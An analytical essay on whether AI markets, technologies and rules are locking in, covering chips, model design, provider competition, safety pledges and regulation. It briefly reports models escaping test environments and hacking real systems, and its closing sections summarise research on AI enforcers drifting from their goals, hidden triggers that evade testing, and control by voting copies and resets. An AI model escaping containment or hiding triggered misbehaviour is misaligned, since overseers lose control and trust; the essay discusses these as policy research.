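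Moving software to another company's chips is easier if the software uses a general framework such as PyTorch, but engineers still have to rewrite and retest the parts they tuned for Nvidia's hardware. Most of the cost is the engineers' time, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips, while the savings do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a rival chip cut that bill by 10 percent, Anthropic would save about $4 billion a year, enough to pay 4,000 engineers a million dollars each. A firm that spends $2 million a year on computing would save $200,000, which might not pay for one engineer.

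Leaving CUDA may therefore cost small users more than they would gain, but cost large users far less than they would gain. Five large buyers dominate this market, and each can switch without waiting for others to do so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

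Several large buyers are already turning to chips other than Nvidia's. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which are the main reason it held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. In October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then tied about $400 billion of future spending to TPUs. Broadcom has also begun to ship OpenAI's own chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Smaller cloud companies have started to consider alternatives too, and The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes AMD winning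 over customers in November 2026.

Nvidia can lose bargaining power before it loses many sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that buyers benefit from Google's TPUs even before they use any, presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to customers who might leave. Nvidia's market share can therefore stay high for some time after its customers become able to switch.

Chips also become outdated quickly, so owning them can't lock a developer into one supplier for long. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A developer has to buy new chips every few years and can then choose another supplier. CUDA can still influence that choice, because the software outlasts the chips.

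The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google therefore usually still depends on the same factories, and rivalry between chip designers doesn't weaken TSMC's position. Learning through use and high fixed costs reinforce each other, because each order gives TSMC more experience and more money to spend on the next generation of factories. TSMC in turn relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build.

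Huawei is the main example of a company outside this arrangement. It developed a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls cut it off from TSMC, and its chips made up about 6 percent of the total in 2025. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Huawei's experience suggests that a company with no other choice can leave TSMC, but that few would accept the drawbacks voluntarily. Manufacturing meets conditions 3 and 4 better than any other layer.

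### The transformer and the hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. The networks began to win major contests only in the 2010s, after researchers ran them on graphics chips that another industry had paid to develop.

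The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, also suited those chips. Many earlier language models read a passage one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so 1,000 words need about a million comparisons and 100,000 words need about ten billion.

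Most of the leading language models whose designs are public have been transformers or close variants. The transformer's success has strengthened its position, because chip makers now plan their hardware around it and programmers have spent years making it run fast. A new design has to compete with both the transformer itself and the hardware and software built for it.

Developers have nevertheless begun to replace parts of the transformer. One alternative, the state-space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the passage. In 2025 IBM and Nvidia released hybrids that combine state-space layers with a few ordinary transformer layers. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released hybrids with three layers of a related, more efficient kind for each full transformer layer. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used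 a hybrid earlier in 2025 but returned to the standard method for its M2 model. One reason was that the software for the more efficient methods was less mature, which is an example of the hardware lottery. MiniMax also worried about how well those methods handled complex reasoning.

The leading American companies reveal little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell how far they have moved from the transformer, the design introduced in 2017. If one of them switched designs, its customers might not notice. Chatbot users don't benefit from other people's chatbots having the same internal design, so no network effect among users holds the transformer in place. A developer can also change a model one layer at a time. The transformer's lead comes mostly from engineering work, and a better design could attract that work within a few years, especially now that AI systems can do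 much of the programming.

### Customers and their model providers

AI providers' shares of corporate spending on language models have shifted considerably, even though few businesses change provider in a year. Over the period that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) covers, OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11 percent of corporate teams changed provider in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

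Market shares can change a lot even when few customers switch, because companies tend to add providers without dropping the old ones. Suppose customers spend $100 in total and the leader earns $50 of it. If total spending doubles and all the new spending goes to rivals, the leader's share falls to 25 percent even though it hasn't lost any customers.

OpenAI had about four times Anthropic's share in 2023, and most of the growth still went to other companies. Any advantage OpenAI had from being first was not enough to lock in the market.

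A broader measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, supports the same conclusion. It adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI service prices, reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent and that the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months.

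Many individuals use several services too. In a survey of 237 chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6 percent used a single service. About 31 percent of Claude's users had switched to it from another service, compared with under 9 percent of ChatGPT's, which is consistent with many people starting with ChatGPT and then trying others. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, however, so most people probably try fewer services.

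The hardest evidence to interpret comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025, when closed models, available only through their owners' services, handled about 80 percent of the text. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost $0.23 and reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance. The paper treats customers' willingness to pay more for closed models as a sign of switching costs.

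But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so the difference in quality may be a better explanation. For a task that uses a million tokens, the closed model costs $1.63 more. If a failed task wastes $30 of someone's time, the closed model is worth the extra money as long as it prevents at least one failure in every 18 tasks. Customers also leave when the savings are large enough. The paper mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

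Providers have a reason to make leaving harder. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that without some friction, providers would cut prices until none of them gained anything from serving customers. Memory is one source of friction. A chatbot that has stored two years of a user's projects and preferences is more useful than a new one, and the user can't easily take that history elsewhere. Switching also becomes harder for businesses when they store documents with a provider or build tools around how one model behaves. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this can leave a company dependent on one provider even when several compete for its business.

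Shared connection standards reduce the friction. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to outside tools such as calendars and databases, and OpenAI and Google said in 2025 that they would support it. Connecting 5 models to 40 tools could take 200 separate pieces of software without a shared standard. A standard reduces that to 45, one for each model and each tool. The protocol works somewhat like the rotary converter, because a company that changes models can keep its tools. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that providers still handle logins and other matters differently, and that stored memory can make it harder to leave a provider even as the price of using a model falls.

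The protocol itself might lock in, since it becomes more valuable as more tools and models use it. That would make it harder for any one provider to lock in its customers, because every company can use the protocol. CUDA, by contrast, favours one company's chips.

Contracts currently do little to hold customers, though they tie Anthropic itself much more tightly to its suppliers. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, examined the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, but it had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it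 must pay for whether or not customers need it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in models could become self-reinforcing inside a single company if each model helped to build the next. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's software. In the collection *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues), Chris McGuire takes earlier figures of this kind as evidence that AI progress has begun to reinforce itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic makes "closing the loop" in this way the core of its business and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

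The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose programming took 40 percent of the time needed to develop a model. If AI eliminated that time, the other 60 percent would remain, and the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Much of that remaining time goes to running experiments, which requires chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. AI can help a company get more from its chips, but a rival with more chips can still run more experiments.

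With a larger speed-up, a lead of the same number of months would amount to more generations of models. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and both need 12 months to develop their next generation. If each generation then shortens the next one's development by 20 percent, both companies pass through the same stages and the follower stays six months behind. At first, six months is half a generation. After five rounds of shortening, a generation takes just under four months, so the same delay is about a generation and a half, and the follower has to compete using models much weaker than the leader's.

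The example can't continue indefinitely, because the intervals add up to only 60 months however many generations there are. At some point experiments, chips or a shortage of good ideas would limit the speed-up. Lock-in depends largely on when that happens and whether the leader has by then gained anything the follower can't also get.

If the leader sells its best model, rivals can also use it to write their own code, although the leader's terms may forbid using it to build a competitor. The leader's private advantage then comes mostly from models it has not released, so this kind of increasing return depends partly on how long companies keep their best models to themselves.

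So far no company has pulled away from the rest. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were already using AI heavily in their research, so this is fairly good evidence against a strong feedback loop in the past. It is much weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research rather than just most of the programming.

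### Falling prices and followers close behind

A lead loses value quickly when others can soon offer the same thing for less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, uses five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

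The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the initial rate, it falls roughly 88 percent in six months, so a company that reaches a new level first can charge extra for it only briefly. However, test scores are an imperfect measure of useful work, and companies may be selling some services at a loss.

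These price cuts weaken a particular model's position more than its maker's. OpenAI produced both the expensive model and the cheap one, so a customer could have saved money without changing provider. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than it seems. This is consistent with the 66 percent of corporate teams that upgraded with a provider they already had. But a company can't rely on an old model's success to stay ahead, so it has to keep producing new ones.

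Developers behind the frontier have stayed close to it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. McGuire put the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train much smaller models from other companies to reason. The owner of a strong model can restrict access to it, but if the owner sells its answers, it can't easily stop other developers from training on them.

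*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that credible open models can limit prices without winning many customers, because they give customers an alternative. SemiAnalysis describes Google's chips as having the same effect on Nvidia's prices.

The company with the strongest sales has also changed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion a few months later, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. By June it was ahead of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which said the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of its recent models and that OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Locked-in customers would not have responded so quickly to a few disappointing releases.

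### A small group, or one firm after another

The best argument that this market will lock in is that the leading companies could stay ahead as a group. Revenue pays for chips, chips make better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that the cost of training a frontier model has grown exponentially even as the price of using one has fallen, which makes scale a bigger barrier to new companies. *The Inference Bottleneck* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major providers for businesses in April 2026. These three could keep overtaking each other for decades while nobody else could afford to join them. If AI-run research then favored whichever company had the most chips, even a brilliant newcomer would fall further behind.

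Liebowitz and Margolis offer a counterargument in their 1999 book on Microsoft, which describes software markets as a series of temporary monopolies, with a better product displacing the leader within a few years. Microsoft Word replaced WordPerfect, for example, and Excel replaced the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet. Even a company with most of the market had to worry about the next product. The changes in AI since 2023 fit this description well, and DeepSeek's rise shows that a newcomer could still compete.

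Arthur cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as cases where a lead grew into dominance. Myspace and AltaVista had been ahead earlier, so an early lead did not protect them, but Google has since dominated web search for more than two decades. A market can change leaders several times and then stop changing. Three years of changing leaders therefore show that AI providers had not locked in by 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about whether providers will have locked in by 2036.

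### What one decision could fix

Even where a layer of the industry reinforces itself, a single decision determines the outcome only if nobody else would soon have made the same choice and nobody can reverse it. Few decisions in the industry come close to meeting both conditions.

| Layer | Choice that might have been decisive | Would someone else have made it? | Who could undo its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
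| Chip software | Nvidia's launch of CUDA in 2006 | Probably, in another form | Large buyers, for their own work |
| Model design | Google researchers' publication of the transformer in 2017 | Probably, within a few years | Any developer with a better design |
| Connection standard | Anthropic's release of the Model Context Protocol in 2024 | Probably, in another form | The main providers together |
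| AI-run research | A leader's decision to keep its best model private | Uncertain | Rivals, if they are close enough behind |

Among the past choices, Nvidia's investment in CUDA has the best claim to being a critical juncture. AMD introduced a tool for the same purpose in 2006, so programmers would have had some way to use graphics chips without Nvidia. But Nvidia kept investing in its platform for years before AI made it very profitable, and a less patient company might have stopped. The decision to continue helps explain why Nvidia earned most of the early profits, but it no longer determines which chips the largest buyers use. The choice of connection standard matters even less, because another open protocol could have done the same job.

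A very large order can have an effect like the army's in the running example. Anthropic's commitment to TPUs gives programmers more reason to write for them and Google more reason to improve them. But OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can place large orders too, and they have good reasons not to let one supplier win. Manufacturing is more concentrated, but TSMC's position comes from decades of accumulated experience and orders from many customers. A government could disrupt TSMC in a day, though no government or company could create a replacement nearly as fast.

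That leaves AI-run research as the layer where a single company's choice could matter most. Such a choice would be decisive only if the feedback were strong, the leader kept its best models private, and its rivals had neither another route to the same methods nor enough chips to catch up. None of these conditions clearly holds yet. Jessica Brandt, writing in the same collection as McGuire and colleagues, objects to calling competition between the United States and China a "race" because a race has one winner and ends at a single moment. Her objection also applies to the companies, which have so far had to win their customers again with each new model.

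## Whether AI rules and institutions are being fixed now

New York's 1804 keep-right rule has outlasted the wagons that legislators wrote it for. The rules that governments and companies are now writing for AI could likewise outlast today's models and chips.

Nagar and Eaves (2026) argue in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that AI is a critical juncture for institutions around the world. They take the argument from *Why Nations Fail*, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the 1300s the Black Death turned a small difference between institutions in Eastern and Western Europe into a large one. It killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people, and wages rose because workers were scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to cap wages, and serfdom there grew stronger. In Western Europe workers gained power, which weakened feudalism.

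Nagar and Eaves write that Western lords did not cap wages. England's rulers did try, with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but they could not hold wages down for long. Rulers in Western and Eastern Europe therefore differed less in what they wanted than in what they could enforce. This makes the plague a good example of how antecedent conditions shape outcomes, but a weaker example of free choice.

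### Why AI might drive countries apart

Nagar and Eaves give four reasons to expect a similar divergence from AI. One is that AI affects many sectors in different ways, so countries with different industries will adapt different institutions. Another is that AI develops faster than law, so countries meet it with whatever rules they already have. They cite a 2024 study of American social media platforms, which removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law covered copyright but not privacy. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022.

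Access to AI is also very unequal. The United States and China have more than 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are offline. Governments disagree about what AI means for them, whereas in 2020 few doubted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise and appointed the world's first AI minister, while Britain worried about large-scale harm and set up an institute to test models.

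Nagar and Eaves expect the most divergence if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to learn from each other.

These are good reasons to expect countries to respond differently, but most don't explain why the differences would last. A government that misjudges AI in 2026 can copy a better-informed neighbour in 2030. The article comes closest to describing a self-reinforcing mechanism in an example from the Industrial Revolution. British fire insurers made it safer for corporations to build factories, and the corporations' growth built up the insurance industry. AI companies and the firms that test or insure them might come to depend on each other in the same way.

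### How fast the technology is moving

Nagar and Eaves take their figure for the speed of AI progress from METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. They say this length doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's first update of 2026, already called seven months the old estimate. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

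The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024. In three years, about the time that took, the tasks become about 35 times longer if their length doubles every seven months, and about 1,000 times longer if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The new figure seems fairly solid as a measure of test performance, but it may be less reliable for real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

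Rapid AI development can undermine early rules through drift rather than help them last, because a rule written with chatbots in mind may have little effect on AI agents. The EU faced this problem before it had finished its law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to the Commission's proposal.

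### Which institution, and who can choose

Capoccia and Kelemen's first test is to ask which institution the period is critical for. US federal law is one candidate, since Congress has not yet passed a major AI law.

Some of the usual constraints in the United States have loosened. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that during the summer of 2026 models from several leading companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Voters turned against AI and data centres in the November midterm elections. The Democrats won a majority, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

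President Trump can still veto a bill, however, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. This resembles the case in Soifer's framework where a party wants a new law but its opponents can still block it. An opening would come if Trump agreed to a law or enough Republicans voted to override him.

California shows how much can depend on one person. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about its effect on innovation, and Newsom vetoed it under what the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls immense pressure. This near miss is strong evidence that another outcome was possible. The veto affected the kind of law California got, but it didn't prevent the state from passing one. SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they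 manage catastrophic risks, has applied since January 2026.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies wrote rules for themselves before most governments did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of ability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

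Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision by saying that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

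The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if others were lax. It now starts from looser safeguards and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company thinks this way, the industry could settle on either strict or loose safeguards, and no company would want to move first. The 100 firms with the old ordering system were in the same position.

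Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now saw every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Anthropic still kept revising its policy, and lists three more versions between early April and late May.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it may extend the delay in January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. The company's share price rose about 7 percent. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for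 significantly more powerful models.

So Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to pause. It also met a goal it had explicitly called non-binding. In February it set out to build a system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers can, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. A company's written commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do, because it may do more or less than they require. The six-week pause was also short, and much less of a burden than the pause the old policy might have required.

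OpenAI has also been revising its rules for how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganised them around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, and OpenAI needed no outside approval to make the change.

### Laws, chip controls and a president's opinions

The EU's rules have been harder to change. Most requirements for "high-risk" AI, the category for sensitive uses, were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, and until August 2028 for a second group of systems. The requirements themselves stayed the same, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time.

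The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the law too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But the EU also added restrictions on AI-made intimate images of people who haven't consented, as the public policy professor Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's essay *EU AI Act implementation*. The EU thus combined layering, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, with a delay.

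The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. At about the start of 2026, McGuire and colleagues described a decision to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips. McGuire thought the sales could add two to three years' growth to China's domestic computing power in a single year. In November the government tightened a different part of the policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes off a way of using chips without importing them, so it doesn't simply reverse the earlier decision.

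Trump's statements changed faster than any of these rules, though his tone softened much more than his position on binding law. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he gathered technology executives to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, "morally binding" pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

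International promises are even weaker. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### What the reversals mean

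| Area | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | The pledge to pause | Existing safeguards and a published framework |
| EU AI Act | Start dates for high-risk systems | The duties themselves |
| US chip controls | Which chips and uses need permission | Export licensing as a tool |
| White House position | Its tone about the dangers | Opposition to robust regulation |

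These changes could mean that AI policy is at an open juncture, where no choice has locked in yet but a later one will. They could also mean that there is no juncture and deeper causes will produce much the same rules whatever anyone decides this year. Or AI policy may be so chronically unstable that no choice lasts.

We can't tell which is right by counting reversals. In Arthur's model, technology A's lead moves up and down before lock-in exactly as it does in a market with constant returns, where lock-in never happens. The answer depends on whether decisions become harder to reverse over time. That is hard to judge after three years, but we can compare how many people had to agree to each change. Anthropic and OpenAI could each rewrite their own policies. The EU needed its Parliament and member states to agree before it could amend the AI Act, and they moved the dates but kept the duties.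 This fits Pierson's argument that rules are hardest to change when many parties can block changes, though four cases are too few to prove it.

Chronic instability fits poorly, because the right-hand column of the table contains too much. The case for no juncture is stronger. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the United States and China regulate AI in ways that reflect deep differences between them. If the EU regulates AI cautiously because it regulates most products cautiously, then its AI law has a constant cause, and the past few years needn't have been a juncture. To show that AI had magnified the differences, as Nagar and Eaves predict, a researcher would have to find that the EU and the United States differ more on AI than they already did on, say, data protection.

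American federal law is most plausibly at an open juncture, or about to reach one. The EU made its main choices between 2021 and 2024 and now seems to be adjusting them gradually. Company pledges have changed too easily for any one of them to count as a juncture.

### Who would defend today's rules

Early rules can also last because they give some people a reason to keep them. The best example so far is the published safety framework. Anthropic started the practice voluntarily, other companies copied it, and California, New York and the EU now require something similar. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it could not have dropped its whole framework without breaking the law. If Anthropic had published nothing in 2023, another company or a regulator might have come up with the idea of a framework, but perhaps with different contents.

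Testing AI systems is becoming a business as well. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who depend on this work would have reason to defend any law that required it. Lawyers are specialising too. LawAI, a research institute, has announced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models.

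Other groups have organised against regulation. In February 2026 Meta started a $65 million campaign to support state candidates who favour the AI industry. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, but The Oxford Blue's *How did AI turn political* reports that it was repeatedly postponed after challenges from xAI and the federal government. In Europe, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Luke Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased to have more time. Once the banks have paid to comply, they might want to keep the requirements, because scrapping them would help competitors that had not paid.

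Several academic works from 2025 and 2026 argue more broadly that early choices will last. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's work to AI and emphasises how power determines which institutions prevail. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects a form of "governance lock-in". The term seems too strong, since regulators could widen their focus next year unless something prevents them.

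*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls early technical and governance choices "foundational imprints", and gives the example of releasing a model's weights instead of selling access to it. This is a better case of lock-in, because a company cannot recall copies of weights it has published, so no later policy can fully undo the release. How much that matters depends on how long the model stays useful.

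LawAI argues that governments should make "radical efforts to preserve optionality", that is, to keep future choices open. Williams and Freund similarly warn against settling on one approach to AI safety too early. But waiting doesn't keep every option open. Nagar and Eaves point out that a government that doesn't adapt its laws is choosing to keep the old ones. The platforms that left deepfakes online, for example, were following rules that nobody had designed for deepfakes.

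The US government's centre for AI standards may show how a flexible arrangement becomes a lasting one. The centre has worked with companies and with its British counterpart, and it survived the administration's decision to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, though its name changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei has suggested that Congress could let the centre decide when a company must pause. Anthropic dropped its own pledge in a day, but removing the centre's power would require another act of Congress, and by then the centre's staff, the evaluators and the companies that had already complied might all oppose repeal.

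## Whether advanced AI could hold an outcome in place for good

Past lock-ins all depended on people to keep them going. QWERTY needs typists to learn it, and the Paris traffic rule needed drivers to obey it. The officials and companies that might defend today's AI rules could still change their minds, retire or lose power. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on people, because machines could enforce an arrangement without ageing or losing interest in it.

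Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They ask why governments that wanted to last forever did not. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of all gods but one, and the old religion returned after his death. New technologies have also spread new beliefs, as printing spread Protestantism, and soldiers have joined coups. A world government run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, no succession problem and no human soldiers to rebel.

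### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They measure the uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition.

The definition is broader than the one that fits keyboards and traffic, because it also covers a ruler who could repeal a law at any time but will never want to. It is unclear whether such a law counts as lock-in under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from a society that has reflected for centuries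 and is still willing to listen, but is unlikely to change its mind.

### How an AI-run institution could last

Suppose a world government wants to ban a type of weapon forever. A written law would leave gaps when someone invented a new weapon, and the people who wrote it would no longer be alive to fill them. The government could instead teach an AI system what the ban is for and how it applies to many borderline cases, then store that system to interpret the law.

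Storing the file accurately is the easy part. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the file, and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies will be wrong there about once in 100,000 times, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. Keeping the copies in different places protects them against fires and earthquakes.

The AI systems that enforce the ban have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. For important decisions, the government could therefore run several unchanged copies of the original interpreter, give them the facts in different orders and let them vote. Other systems would test the enforcers and often reset them to an earlier state. The enforcers would also watch for anyone building a rival institution or a forbidden weapon.

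Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about defending a dominant institution solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to their goals. Copies do not help if the original learned a slightly wrong goal, because they all have the same flaw. Tests can also miss a flaw. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. It could easily check those factors, but its testers could not find them, so they would have to detect the problem by examining the system's internal workings.

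A sufficiently cautious institution could also stop its systems from considering troubling questions, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve this. But they claim only that such stability is feasible, and only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution.

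### From ten years of power to permanent power

The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is answering the objection that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything we do now will eventually wash out. He describes several developments that would give people more control over the distant future:

- AI systems could enforce a constitution, or a treaty between countries, indefinitely.
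- Rulers could live indefinitely, or copy themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- People could design the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, who come after them.
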